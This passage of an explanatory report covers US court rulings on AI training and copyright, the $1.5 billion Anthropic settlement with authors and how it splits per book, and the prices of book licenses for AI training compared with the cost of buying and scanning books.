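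The first was market harm. Chhabria thought a model could reduce human authors' sales by flooding the market with competing books, even if it copied none of their sentences. This argument is called market dilution. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had offered no evidence of it. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sums up the decision by saying that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of "poor lawyering". This summary is blunt, but it shows why later plaintiffs such as Cognella plead dilution in detail.

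Chhabria also treated acquisition and training together, whereas Alsup had separated them. Meta had downloaded the books from shadow libraries to train on them, and Chhabria judged the downloads by that purpose. He left the claim about uploading for later, and by July 2026 a trial was scheduled on the remaining issues.

A judge who followed Chhabria on both training and piracy would give authors a better chance of winning on training, provided they had evidence, but would weaken the piracy claim that forced Anthropic to settle. In its counterclaim against Gilbert, Anthropic asks for almost exactly Chhabria's treatment of downloads. It may have more trouble than Meta, because Alsup found that it kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them.

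The first appeals court decision on AI training came in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a suit filed in 2020. ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing search tool. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that this was not fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI. The decision helps copyright owners when a direct competitor trains on their material, but it did not involve pirated books and does not bind courts in California or New York.

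A ruling in the OpenAI cases would matter more to book authors. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let authors proceed with a claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their copyrights (Smith, *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*). Lawyers had expected the fair use question to reach him in August 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *The open questions in US generative AI copyright litigation*). The cases were still pending in November (Authors Alliance, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026).

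### Whether other companies settled

Commentators disagreed about what would happen next. *Anthropic's settlement with authors may be the 'first domino to fall'* (Nolan, 2025) raised the possibility on August 27, 2025, that other companies would follow. A day later, Bloomberg Government reported the opposite view from lawyers, who said the Bartz authors had an unusual combination of advantages: a piracy claim, a judge who had already rejected the main defense to it, a certified class and a trial only months away.

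The second prediction has held so far, as no other developer is publicly known to have settled a suit over pirated books. The August 2026 map by ChatGPT Is Eating the World shows partial settlements in the record labels' suits against two AI music companies, Suno and Uncharted Labs, which makes Udio. Those deals came after Anthropic's, but they are weak evidence that its settlement led others to settle, because they concern recordings and a different industry.

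No judge appears to have certified another class of authors against an AI developer. Duane Morris' *Gen AI class action key decisions trends* (2025) describes a different AI case in which the court denied certification in 2025 because of how the plaintiffs had defined the class. Without a certified class, other developers have not faced the pressure that Anthropic did. A company's size also affects that pressure. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bloomberg Government that Microsoft and Meta could "withstand practically anything" in damages, though they would want to avoid a large payment.

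## Licensing deals and the dispute over a price per book

The settlement set a widely quoted price of about $3,000 per book. That money compensates for past piracy and gives Anthropic no right to train on the books. Authors have received between about $25 and $2,500 per title from licenses that allow training. The best-known of these licenses predates Alsup's ruling, and no AI company or publisher appears to have said publicly that the settlement led it to sign one.

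### What each book earns

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the deductions from the fund in its July 2026 approval order. The payment per work is the remainder divided by the number of claimed works.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Litigation expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for future costs, mainly administration | −$18,220,000 |
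| Awards to the three class representatives | −$45,000 |
| Left for copyright owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per work, with 440,490 works claimed | About $3,127 |

Writer Beware published the same calculation, by the novelist Courtney Milan. The final figure will differ slightly. Interest will raise it, and any unspent part of the reserve could add up to $40 a work. Late claims lower it, to about $3,063 a work with the 449,731 works claimed by September.

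For most trade books, the author and the publisher each receive half of the payment, or roughly $1,550. Payments for educational works are split by the percentages in their contracts. An author who has recovered the rights from the publisher keeps the whole payment.

The equal split brings large publishers a lot of money. The British publisher Bloomsbury told investors in *$1.5bn Anthropic Settlement Approved* (2026) that the settlement included 14,087 of its titles. At $1,500 per title, its half would be about $21 million if all the titles are claimed and no author has recovered the rights. That would be a substantial sum for Bloomsbury, which had £29.2 million in net cash in February 2026.

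Many authors resent the split. Writer Beware quotes one whose publisher failed to register three books, which cost the author about $4,500. The publisher will still collect half the payment for the two books it did register. The Authors Guild (2026), which represents American writers, asked publishers in September to give up their claims on books long out of print and to pay authors for works the publishers had failed to register.

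Twenty objectors told Martínez-Olguín that the settlement amount was too low. Veltman (2026) reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors consider $3,100 a title small compensation for the continuing threat from generative AI. The Guild agrees that the settlement "does not come close to remedying the harm" to publishing. These complaints are mostly about what AI could do to writers' livelihoods rather than what the piracy claims were worth in court.

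### What the payment covers

The settlement pays for past piracy of registered books, at about four times the $750 statutory minimum. In approving it, Martínez-Olguín also cited Alsup's comparison with an earlier settlement, rejected by a judge in 2011, over Google's book scanning. The Anthropic payment per book is about ten times the most that the Google settlement would have paid. The statutory minimum and the Google settlement both concern legal claims, so neither indicates what a training license should cost.

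The risk of a trial strongly influenced the settlement amount. Anthropic had warned that damages could reach $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. That is roughly the maximum of $150,000 per book multiplied by seven million books, far more books than the final list contained. But even a small chance of such a verdict could justify paying much more than the books would have cost in a shop.

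The price per book also depends on which books one counts. The $1.5 billion settlement comes to $300 per book when divided among the five million unique works in Anthropic's estimate. The commonly cited figure of $3,000 is ten times higher because it leaves out most of the pirated books, whose owners received nothing.

Trip Adler, co-founder of the licensing company Created by Humans, described the settlement as "just a payment for the piracy" in Written Word Media's podcast interview *AI Rights and the Future of Publishing*. He said this even though he would benefit if AI companies treated $3,000 per book as the going rate.

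### What licenses have paid

Few publishers disclose a price per book. The main deals and offers with some public information are:

| Deal or offer | Date | Term | Price | Uses | Author's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins, reportedly with Microsoft | November 2024 | Three years | $5,000 per title | Training, with limits on quotation | Half |
| Wiley, with several companies | From 2024 | Not public | About $112 million over three fiscal years | AI development | Set by existing contracts |
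| Taylor & Francis | From 2024 | Not public | Millions of dollars in total | Not fully public | Not public |
| Created by Humans | Around early 2025 | Varies, can be permanent for training | Negotiated for each deal | Training or looking up text | 80% if the author holds all the rights |
| Two publishers' estimates to one author | After the ruling | Not public | About $25 and under $100, paid to the author | Training | Not public |
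| Google, with six publishers | 2026 | Not public | Not public | AI features for ebook readers | Not public |

The HarperCollins license is the most detailed public example. It covered selected older nonfiction, and authors had to opt in, according to Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024). HarperCollins paid them separately instead of counting the money against their royalties. The AI company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft, promised not to train on pirated books. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* adds that the company had to limit outputs to 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text.

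Authors and agents disagreed about the offer. Daniel Kibblesmith, a children's author, called it "abominable". Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, thought $2,500 a book could be "meaningful money" for someone with ten titles. The literary agent Robert Gottlieb questioned the three-year limit, because a developer cannot easily remove a book's influence from a trained model when the license expires. If the developer may keep using the models it trained during those years, the $5,000 pays for nearly permanent use of the book in those models.

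The Guild also objected to the publisher taking half. Its *AI Licensing for Authors* recommends that authors receive 75% to 85% of the income from most licenses, and reports that some academic presses offer only 25%. Under the Guild's split, an author would get $3,750 to $4,250 from a $5,000 license, more than the entire settlement payment for a book.

*Microsoft Offers Authors $5,000 to Train AI on Their Books* (Price, 2025) quotes the economist Emily Oster, who thought Microsoft was offering a flat price to establish that training rights were worth $5,000. She argued that the company approached authors with older books because many of them no longer earned royalties and would welcome the money. If Oster is right, Microsoft was trying to set a benchmark price ten months before Anthropic's settlement.

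Academic publishers had also been selling licenses before the ruling. Publishers Weekly's *An AI Licensing Primer for Book Publishers* (2024) describes multimillion-dollar agreements by Wiley and Taylor & Francis. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Wraps Up Divestiture Program, Looks at AI Opportunities* (2024) reports that technology companies then mainly wanted Wiley's books, not its research journals. Wiley said it paid copyright holders under their existing contracts. Some academic authors complained that they could not opt out of such deals. The Bookseller's *HarperCollins signs contract with tech company to use limited number of titles* reports that Cambridge University Press, by contrast, asked 20,000 of its authors for permission.

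Created by Humans lets authors offer books to many AI companies at once. Authors choose which uses to allow and have seven days to decline any deal the company negotiates. According to the Authors Guild's *FAQs on the Created by Humans AI Licensing Platform*, the company keeps 20% and divides the rest among the rightsholders. The company sells training rights separately from "reference rights", which allow an AI system to look up passages while answering a question. The Guild advises the company and receives 1% of the fees of authors it brings to the platform.

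Friedman's *Created by Humans Officially Launches* reports that the company had sold no licenses when it launched. At that point, a training license was to cover a single model. Poets & Writers' *An AI Licensing Platform Takes Off* reports that Adler expected each deal to pay hundreds to thousands of dollars. After Anthropic settled, he told Written Word Media that offers had ranged from very low sums to tens of thousands of dollars a book. He warned that authors would probably earn smaller amounts from many companies, not a large fee from one or two. Offers are weaker evidence than completed sales, and Adler named no buyers or exact prices.

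Dan Cohen, a historian who writes the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, reported the smallest known amounts. After the ruling, he wrote that a university press had asked to license his book for training and expected to pay him less than $100. Another of his publishers estimated $25 in royalties per title for the year. These are payments to the author, so the AI companies may be paying more. If the author's share were 25%, for example, a $25 royalty would imply a license fee of $100.

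### Whether the settlement changed licensing

The first large deals made public after the ruling came too early to reflect the settlement's price. On September 4, 2025, a day before the settlement's terms became public, Hershberger (2025) reported in *Wiley Sales Dip in Q1* that Wiley had completed a $20 million project with a large technology company on behalf of other publishers. Wiley had also announced a partnership with Anthropic in July, but Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025) describes the partnership as intended to bring AI into scholarly research, which is different from licensing books for training.

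Wiley's later results show no jump in demand. Hershberger (2026), in *Wiley Expects AI Sales to Multiply*, reports that Wiley earned $23 million from AI licenses in fiscal 2024, about $40 million in 2025 and $49 million in 2026. Wiley's fiscal year begins in May, so almost all of fiscal 2026 came after the ruling. Growth slowed from about 74% to about 22% that year, and Wiley expected just over $50 million for the next one. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, license income was $14 million, and Hershberger (2026), in *Fewer AI Licenses Drive Wiley to a Soft Quarter*, linked the company's weak results to a drop in licensing. In the same quarter a year earlier, Wiley's research division alone had earned $16 million from AI licenses. These figures suggest that the settlement didn't set off a rush to buy licenses, but they don't prove that the ruling reduced demand, because one publisher's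 sales can depend on a few large contracts.

Other publishers are still making deals. Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026) quotes a Publishers Weekly report on a "growing number" of licenses. The same report describes Google's agreement with Penguin Random House, Macmillan, Bloomsbury and three other publishers. Google will let people who buy ebooks from its store ask questions about the text and make quizzes from it. The agreement concerns what readers can do with a book, so it is little evidence of the price of training rights.

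The wider market seems to be moving in the same direction. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026, found that training was becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Publishers increasingly want payment when a chatbot summarizes their work for a user. Wiley's recurring AI revenue rose from $1 million to $8 million in a year, which suggests some customers now pay for continuing access.

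Lawsuits may also discourage companies from buying training licenses. Adler said that companies facing suits were reluctant to buy them. A likely reason is that buying them helps prove that a market for them exists. Alsup gave that market no weight, but another judge might count harm to it against fair use. The Copyright Alliance, an association of copyright owners, cites existing deals in its list *AI Licensing* (2025) as evidence of "robust and expanding licensing markets". A $5,000 license could therefore cost a company much more than $5,000 if it weakens the company's fair use defense.

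### The argument over a benchmark

Publishers' and authors' groups see the settlement as support for paid licensing. The Association of American Publishers welcomed the final approval and argued that training "can easily be licensed like every other digital use". The Authors Guild wrote in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) that the settlement "sets no ceiling" on future claims and that mass piracy "carries a hefty price tag". Adler called the payment "just the beginning of a lot more to come".

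The settlement probably helps copyright owners negotiate with a company that pirated their books. If the talks fail, they can sue, and Anthropic's payment gives both sides an idea of what a suit might cost. The help is limited because Anthropic faced a certified class and an imminent trial, while an individual owner of an unregistered book poses a much weaker threat.

A company that never pirated the books can refuse the license, buy a copy and rely on Alsup's ruling. The owner has no piracy claim against it to give up, so the company has little reason to pay $3,000.

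The $3,000 figure isn't especially high for a license. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* noted the $5,000 HarperCollins price alongside it. An author who could get HarperCollins's terms would gain nothing by citing the settlement. Someone offered $25 would have more reason to cite it, but the buyer would probably have cheaper options.

### The cost of scanning

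The biggest obstacle to a high license price is that AI companies can buy and scan print books instead. Anthropic's exact costs are secret, but it bought millions of books and spent tens of millions of dollars. As a rough estimate, even $90 million spread over only two million books would be $45 each. The spending and purchase figures may not cover exactly the same period, and a scarce book could cost far more.

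The table applies this estimate and the known prices to the 482,460 books on the Works List.

| Option | Cost per book | Cost for the whole list | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning | About $45 | $22 million | A copy it can keep and, under Alsup's ruling, train on |
| Settlement | About $3,100 | $1.5 billion | An end to claims over past copying |
| License at the HarperCollins price | $5,000 | $2.4 billion | Permission to train for three years, with limited quotation |

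At these prices, a license costs more than 100 times as much as a scan. If buying and scanning a book is lawful, a developer has no reason to pay much more than $45 for permission to train on the same text. Authors and publishers might receive none of the money spent on scanning, because they get no royalty when someone buys a used book. The low payments Cohen described are consistent with this limit, although he did not say how his publishers calculated them.

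Microsoft's reported $5,000 offer may still be consistent with this argument. It came seven months before Alsup ruled, when the company could not yet rely on a decision that scanning and training were lawful. Microsoft also received permission to reproduce short passages, and may have wanted to establish a price, as Oster suggested.

### What a license can add

A license can cover text that a developer cannot buy in print, such as unpublished manuscripts or forthcoming revised editions. It can also provide clean digital files, which avoid scanning errors. Alsup's ruling on format changes concerned purchased print books, so it does not clearly allow a company to copy ebooks that it bought under restrictive terms. These advantages could be valuable for current reference works but matter much less for an old novel that sells for a few dollars secondhand.

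AI companies also have a reason to pay for licenses because Alsup did not rule on infringing outputs. A company that wants to quote books at length, or build a product around them, may need permission even if its training was lawful. This fits the shift Kelly found and suggests that authors may earn more from what AI systems show users than from training.

Finally, a license protects the buyer if a higher court rejects Alsup's view. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance of that and expects to pay the $750 minimum for each book if it happens. Its expected damages are $150 a book. Adding $45 for the scan gives $195, the most it should pay for a license on these grounds alone. If it expected to pay $3,000 a book in damages, the limit would rise to $645. To justify a $5,000 license, it would have to expect to pay almost $25,000 a book if the court ruled that way. Legal fees and the risk of a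 court ordering it to withdraw a model would raise these limits, while the chance that many owners would never sue would lower them.

If a court ruled that training requires permission, a developer could no longer avoid a license by buying and scanning a book, so the low cost of doing that would no longer hold down license prices.
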